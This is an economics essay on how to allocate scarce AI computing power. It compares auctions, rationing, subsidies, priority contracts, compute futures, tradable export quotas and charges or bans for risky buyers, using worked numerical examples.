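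The highest bidder for compute may not be the buyer who values it most. One reason is that some buyers give up more than others for each dollar they spend. In Condorelli's example, a buyer who values an item at v and faces an opportunity cost of money r will pay v ÷ (1 + r). A university that must give up $2 of other research for every dollar it spends on compute has an r of 1, so it will bid $6 for a unit worth $12 to it. A company with plenty of cash and an r of zero will bid $8 for a unit worth $8 to it, and win. Buyers may also bid more to keep competitors out. Condorelli notes that established companies often do this in radio spectrum auctions, and a large cloud company might do the same with accelerators.

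### Unequal budgets

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, compared a market price with the simplest form of rationing, an equal share for everyone. He let each buyer demand

units = a − b × λ × p + ε

where p is the price and a and b are the same for everyone. The number λ (lambda) is how much a dollar matters to the buyer, so it is high for a poor one, and it averages 1. The number ε (epsilon) is how far the buyer's need is above or below average. The ideal share is what each buyer would purchase if all had the same income. Weitzman scored both methods by the average squared gap between what people get and that ideal:

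- Equal rations miss by the variance of ε, because they ignore differences in need.
- The market misses by (b × p)² times the variance of λ, because it favours buyers with more money.

In this example, four laboratories share 200 units. Two are rich (λ = 0.5) and two are poor (λ = 1.5), and one laboratory in each pair has a great need for compute. The middle columns show what each laboratory gets when b × p is 30, and the last column shows what each gets after growth in demand has doubled the price.

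| Laboratory | Ideal share | Equal ration | Market | Market at twice the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, great need | 70 | 50 | 85 | 100 |
| Rich, small need | 30 | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| Poor, great need | 70 | 50 | 55 | 40 |
| Poor, small need | 30 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| Average squared miss | 0 | 400 | 225 | 900 |

The market does better than equal rations at the lower price. Equal rations do better at the higher price, because the market then gives a poor laboratory with a great need less than a rich one with a small need. Only the price differs between the two cases. Weitzman noted that a higher market price favours rationing if nothing else changes, so his argument is stronger after a year of steep rises in rents for computing power.

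Officials could test this with purchasing data. Weitzman showed that the market does better than rationing if the variance of purchases among buyers with similar budgets is more than half the variance among all buyers. For the laboratories, these variances are 400 and 625 at the lower price, so the market does better. At the higher price they are 400 and 1,300, so rationing does better.

Weitzman admitted that his measure ignores who receives the buyers' money, which he thought "might just be the most relevant consideration of all", and that it takes supply as fixed. He meant it for goods such as basic food, medical help and education, whose fair distribution a society may want for its own sake. University research might be close enough to education to qualify, but it is hard to make the same case for a start-up's shopping assistant, however tight the start-up's budget.

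### Companies, universities and cash

In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) gave two reasons for selling below the market price. Officials may use a visible label, such as low income, to identify a group that deserves help, or they may infer need from a buyer's unwillingness to pay much. Both reasons weaken when the buyers are companies. A dollar in the public budget usually does more good than a dollar left with a company that bids for spectrum or oil leases, so the government should normally sell to the highest bidder. The same reasoning favours an auction when companies such as Amazon and Microsoft compete for AI computing power.

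The case is less clear for universities, which are easy to identify and can't raise prices to pay for compute. Akbarpour and colleagues find that for such groups it is often best to give away the lowest-quality goods by lottery and sell the better ones at reduced prices. A public programme could offer free time on old A100s and charge researchers' grants a reduced price for time on Blackwells. Researchers who could manage with the older chips would then have a reason to leave the newer ones to others.

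The argument for free goods also gets weaker if the government can give the group money, since a university with a bigger grant can choose between compute, staff and laboratory equipment. In one version of their model that allows cash payments, Akbarpour and colleagues find that a lottery should never cover more than about 20% of the goods if a dollar of revenue does as much good as a dollar given to an average member of the group, or about 10% if it does twice as much good. These numbers depend on assumptions chosen to keep the mathematics simple, and the model holds supply fixed. In a shortage, larger grants would push up the rents that universities pay for compute.

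### Selling places in the queue

A seller can also charge for priority. Chao and Wilson (1987), in *Priority Service*, analysed a menu of contracts that differ in how likely the customer is to be served when supply runs short. Each contract costs what the customer would expect to pay for the same service at changing spot prices.

Suppose a cloud company has 100 accelerators on four days out of five. On the fifth it has 60, perhaps because of repairs or a rated order from the government. Customers use all 100 on a normal day. An hour is worth $6 to the customers using 60 of the accelerators and $2 to those using the other 40. If the company cuts customers off at random on the fifth day, it delivers an average of $264 of value per hour. If it cuts off only the $2 users, it delivers $360.

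The company can offer guaranteed service for an extra 80 cents an hour, charged every day, without knowing which customers are which. Guaranteed service on one day in five is worth an average of $1.20 an hour to the $6 users, who buy it, and 40 cents to the $2 users, who don't. Chao and Wilson found that a few priority classes achieve most of the possible gain, and that if the seller refunds the extra revenue equally, every customer does at least as well as under random cuts. A commercial cloud company has no reason to make that refund, so its low-priority customers may do worse.

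Cloud reservations and spot contracts work in much the same way. *Economics of Spot Instance Service* (2023) presents a model in which on-demand service attracts the customers willing to pay the most, and spot service attracts those willing to pay somewhat less. Suppose on-demand time costs $3 an hour and spot time $1, and interruptions halve the value of spot time. A customer who values an uninterrupted hour at more than $4 chooses on-demand, one who values it at between $2 and $4 chooses spot, and one who values it at less than $2 buys nothing. If the spot price reaches $1.50, spot service loses all its customers because it gives no more value per dollar than on-demand service.

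How well priority contracts suit AI depends on how steady demand is. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, found that these contracts can capture most of the gains of a spot market if customers' preferences are stable. An AI company's needs can change within weeks when a product becomes popular. Chao and Wilson (1990), in *Optimal Contract Period for Priority Service*, show that the best contract length balances the cost of renegotiating against the loss from an outdated ranking. Long cloud reservations save negotiation but can leave chips with a customer whose project has failed. Letting that customer sublet the chips would fix much of this problem.

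### Free compute for researchers

Some governments give researchers compute without asking for bids. In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, using computing power contributed by federal agencies and private companies. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools EU and national money to buy supercomputers and gives researchers time on them. Researchers submit project proposals, and reviewers compare them.

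In the example, a programme like this sets aside 40 units for B before the auction. Reviewers can judge the public benefit, which B's bid doesn't reflect. But if the programme rents its capacity in the same tight market, it pays $10 a unit, so the 40 units cost taxpayers $400.

Programme managers measure the shortage by the oversubscription rate, which is the computing time that applicants request divided by the time available. This rate is a poor guide to need when the time is free. Suppose 500 projects each need 20,000 accelerator-hours and the programme has 5 million, so the rate is 2. Applicants who expect reviewers to halve their requests will ask for 40,000, and the rate rises to 4 although their needs have not changed. The rate can also understate need, because researchers who expect a refusal may not apply.

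Reviewers can catch some inflated requests by comparing the hours requested with the method the applicant describes. This works well for a standard training run but less well for exploratory work, where nobody knows how many attempts will be needed. Even a small price would help, since a researcher who pays 10% of the cost from a grant has a reason to ask only for the hours the project needs. A price would also exclude some researchers without grants, but a programme could waive the charge for them. Review also takes time, and a project may no longer be worth doing after months of waiting for a decision.

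### Futures on the price of compute

A futures contract fixes the price of something now for a later date. In August 2026, CME Group (2026), which runs the largest American futures exchanges, announced two contracts based on hourly rents for Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, measured by the data company Silicon Data. Each contract would represent a month's rent for one chip.

Suppose a laboratory plans to rent 100 H100s in March and buys 100 March contracts at $3.00 an hour. If the index rises to $4.00, the contracts pay the laboratory about $73,000 (100 chips × 730 hours × $1), which covers the rise in its rent. If the index falls to $2.00, the laboratory loses the same amount on the contracts and saves it on rent. Either way, it knows its costs when it writes its budget.

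The contracts follow an index and don't reserve any accelerators, so the laboratory still has to find the chips. In a severe shortage it could receive its $73,000 and find none to rent. The hedge also depends on the accuracy of the index, and published measures of H100 rents have differed by almost 30%. A public price for next year would still help lenders, who could compare a neocloud's revenue forecast with what traders expect.

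CME planned to open trading in GPU futures on 5 October but wouldn't have approval by then, Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, extended its review by at least 60 days, so trading can't begin before early 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 聯合新聞網 in *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*. The commission worried about manipulation, because GPU rents are hard to observe and a few suppliers control them. A large supplier that held futures could raise its rents for a few weeks and profit on the contracts. By late October the commission had received more than 100 responses to its request for comment, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*.

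According to Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained about the long review when the prediction-market company Kalshi already offered a similar product. The Financial Times said Kalshi's product was only planned, and found no public market in longer-dated compute futures. Customers can, however, trade compute at current prices on online marketplaces.

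### Trading the right to compute

Google already uses a market to divide scarce accelerators among its own teams. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes a system that uses changing prices to allocate several hundred thousand accelerators for training models, a double-digit percentage of the company's AI chips. This is good evidence that a market in compute can work on a large scale, but Google's conditions are unusually favourable. Google sets every team's budget, so it can correct a price that favours the wrong team. The teams also all belong to Google and are unlikely to pass their chips to a foreign military.

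Markets between strangers are harder to design, partly because compute isn't as uniform as the 100 units in the example. One job may need 1,000 connected accelerators for six weeks and be worthless with 900, while another can use any spare hour. *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (2025) describes the problem of finding prices that account for these differences as "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. It proposes a simpler market that first sets one price from the ratio of waiting jobs to providers willing to work at a minimum rate, then separately matches jobs to machines according to how long each job lasts and when each machine is free.

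Governments could make export quotas tradable too. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given Estonia and India the same cap of 50,000 H100s. If the quotas had been tradable and Estonia had needed only 5,000, it could have sold India the right to import the other 45,000 without changing the worldwide total. Officials would have had to choose that total, but not work out what each country needed.

Trading quotas suits harms that are the same wherever they occur, such as those from carbon dioxide emissions. The harm from a diverted chip, however, depends heavily on who has it. The highest bidder for Estonia's quota might be a front company for smugglers, who can resell chips in China at a premium, so BIS would have to approve every trade and would again be judging individual buyers.

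### Comparing the methods

| Method | What officials must know | Reward for overstating need | In an emergency | Reward for building more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Nothing about the buyers | None, since a higher bid costs money | Works if someone has capacity to sell and the agency can pay | The seller gets the full market price |
| Charges and subsidies | Harm or benefit per unit | Buyers gain by posing as a subsidised group | The same as an auction | The seller gets the market price, and charges go to the government |
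| Tradable quotas | The right total | High if officials give quotas out free | Works if a holder will sell | Little once sales reach the total |
| Priority ratings | Which orders are urgent | High, because a claim costs little | Fast | The seller gets its ordinary price |
| Bans | Which buyers are dangerous | Banned buyers gain by hiding who they are | Quick to impose, slower to lift | The seller loses some customers |

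A charge is better than a ban when officials know the harm but don't know what the compute is worth to the buyer. If C has an urgent medical project that makes a unit worth $20 to it instead of $12, it will still offer $15 after the $5 charge. That is more than A or B will offer, so the auction gives C 60 units. The total is $1,460, against $1,160 if officials had barred C. The 25% of H200 revenue that Washington asked of Nvidia is a kind of charge, but it depends on the chip's price rather than the danger.

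Subsidies tempt other buyers to claim them. If A sets up a research institute that qualifies for B's $8 subsidy, A will offer up to $18 a unit and take its full 80 units, leaving B with 20. The net value falls to $1,080 and the bill for subsidies rises from $320 to $800. Asking buyers about their circumstances won't solve this because, as Akbarpour and colleagues point out, everyone would claim whatever earned better terms. Priority ratings have the same weakness. In 1942, American officers requested the top rating for so many orders that it became meaningless.

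Resale undoes a priority. If B gets 40 units first at $6 each and may sell them, A will pay B up to $10 for each. B makes as much as $160, A and C end up with all the compute, and the net value drops from $980 to $820, the same as under the auction. Weitzman accepted that letting people sell their rations leaves both sides of each sale better off, but he denied that it necessarily gets more of the good to those who need it most. Condorelli goes further, treating a ban on resale as necessary whenever an allocator has good reason to ignore bids. A ban is harder to enforce for compute than for chips, because B could resell access by giving A a password.

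An auction is slow in an emergency if all the capacity is under contract. A health agency fighting an epidemic might offer five times the market rate and still find that no provider has a free accelerator. A rated order avoids this delay by taking chips from other customers. Alternatively, the agency could pay a modest monthly fee beforehand for the right to take over interruptible capacity, as in Chao and Wilson's menu. The displaced customers would have accepted that risk in return for a discount. This works only for emergencies that someone has planned for.

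Higher prices also encourage companies to add capacity. If another unit of compute costs $8 to provide, a supplier will add it at the auction price of $10 but not at a controlled price of $6, even though A would have valued it at $10. Chao and Wilson add that customers' choices among priority contracts show what more capacity is worth to them. For accelerators this effect is slow, because nobody can open a new memory factory within a year. Nvidia also earns such high margins that a somewhat lower price wouldn't stop it making chips. Neoclouds could absorb a lower price less easily, since many borrow heavily, and lenders would hesitate to finance a data centre if officials could redirect its capacity at the ordinary price.

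### When the harm is large and uncertain

These results assume that C's security cost is known. Suppose it is actually $1 a unit, not $5. C's compute is then worth $11 a unit to society, more than A's, and the best division gives B 40 units and C 60, for a total value of $1,220. The $5 charge still keeps C out, so the total is $1,160, which is $60 less.

If officials set the charge at $1 and the true harm is $30, C buys 60 units that each do $18 more harm than good. The net result is a loss of $520, which is $1,680 worse than barring C. Underestimating the harm loses far more value here than overestimating it. If the harm is either $1 or $30, barring C has the higher expected value whenever the chance of $30 is above about 3.4%.

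A charge can allow for uncertain harm. At a 3.4% chance of $30, the average harm is about $2, and a charge of $2 makes C and A equally good customers. So uncertainty alone doesn't rule out pricing, as long as officials can put rough odds on the harm and the government can bear an occasional disaster. But it does undermine the claim that a charge makes up for the damage. If a hostile state trains a dangerous model on C's chips, C can't pay for the consequences, and the state can keep a copy of the model after C's access ends.

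The case for quantity limits is stronger when harm rises suddenly above a certain scale. Suppose C does $1 of harm per unit on its first 30 units and $30 on each one after that, because only a large cluster can train a dangerous model. With a flat charge of $1, C buys all 60 units and the net value is $350. With a flat charge of $5, C buys none and the net value is $1,160. With a cap of 30 units, the net value is $1,190, because C gets only the units that do little harm and A gets the rest. BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP for renting to Chinese companies follows this logic, though nobody can be sure that the danger begins near 12 million.

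In 1974 Weitzman compared price and quantity controls in general. *Rationed price controls and "prices versus quantities"* (2022) describes his setting as one in which producers know the costs and benefits of a good but the regulator has incomplete information about them. He found that a quantity limit is safer when the harm from exceeding the right amount grows quickly, and a price is safer when a wrong limit would be the worse mistake. Ordinary commercial use of compute is closer to the second case, while training by a hostile army may well be closer to the first.

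The case for barring C weakens if C can get compute elsewhere, because only the harm added by the sale counts. If C would use Huawei or smuggled chips and do $4 of the $5 harm anyway, selling to it adds only $1 of harm, and the best division is again the one that serves B and C. Advocates of tight controls therefore need to show that the alternatives are scarce or poor. Without that requirement, a large possible harm could justify barring almost anyone. Current evidence on Chinese chip production mostly supports the advocates.

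Once officials have excluded the buyers they consider dangerous, price is a reasonable way to divide the remaining compute among companies, because their bids reflect fairly well what the chips will earn. Public researchers need a subsidy or a reserved share, because their bids don't reflect most of the good their work does. Nvidia's queue and the cloud companies' contracts don't account for that benefit either.
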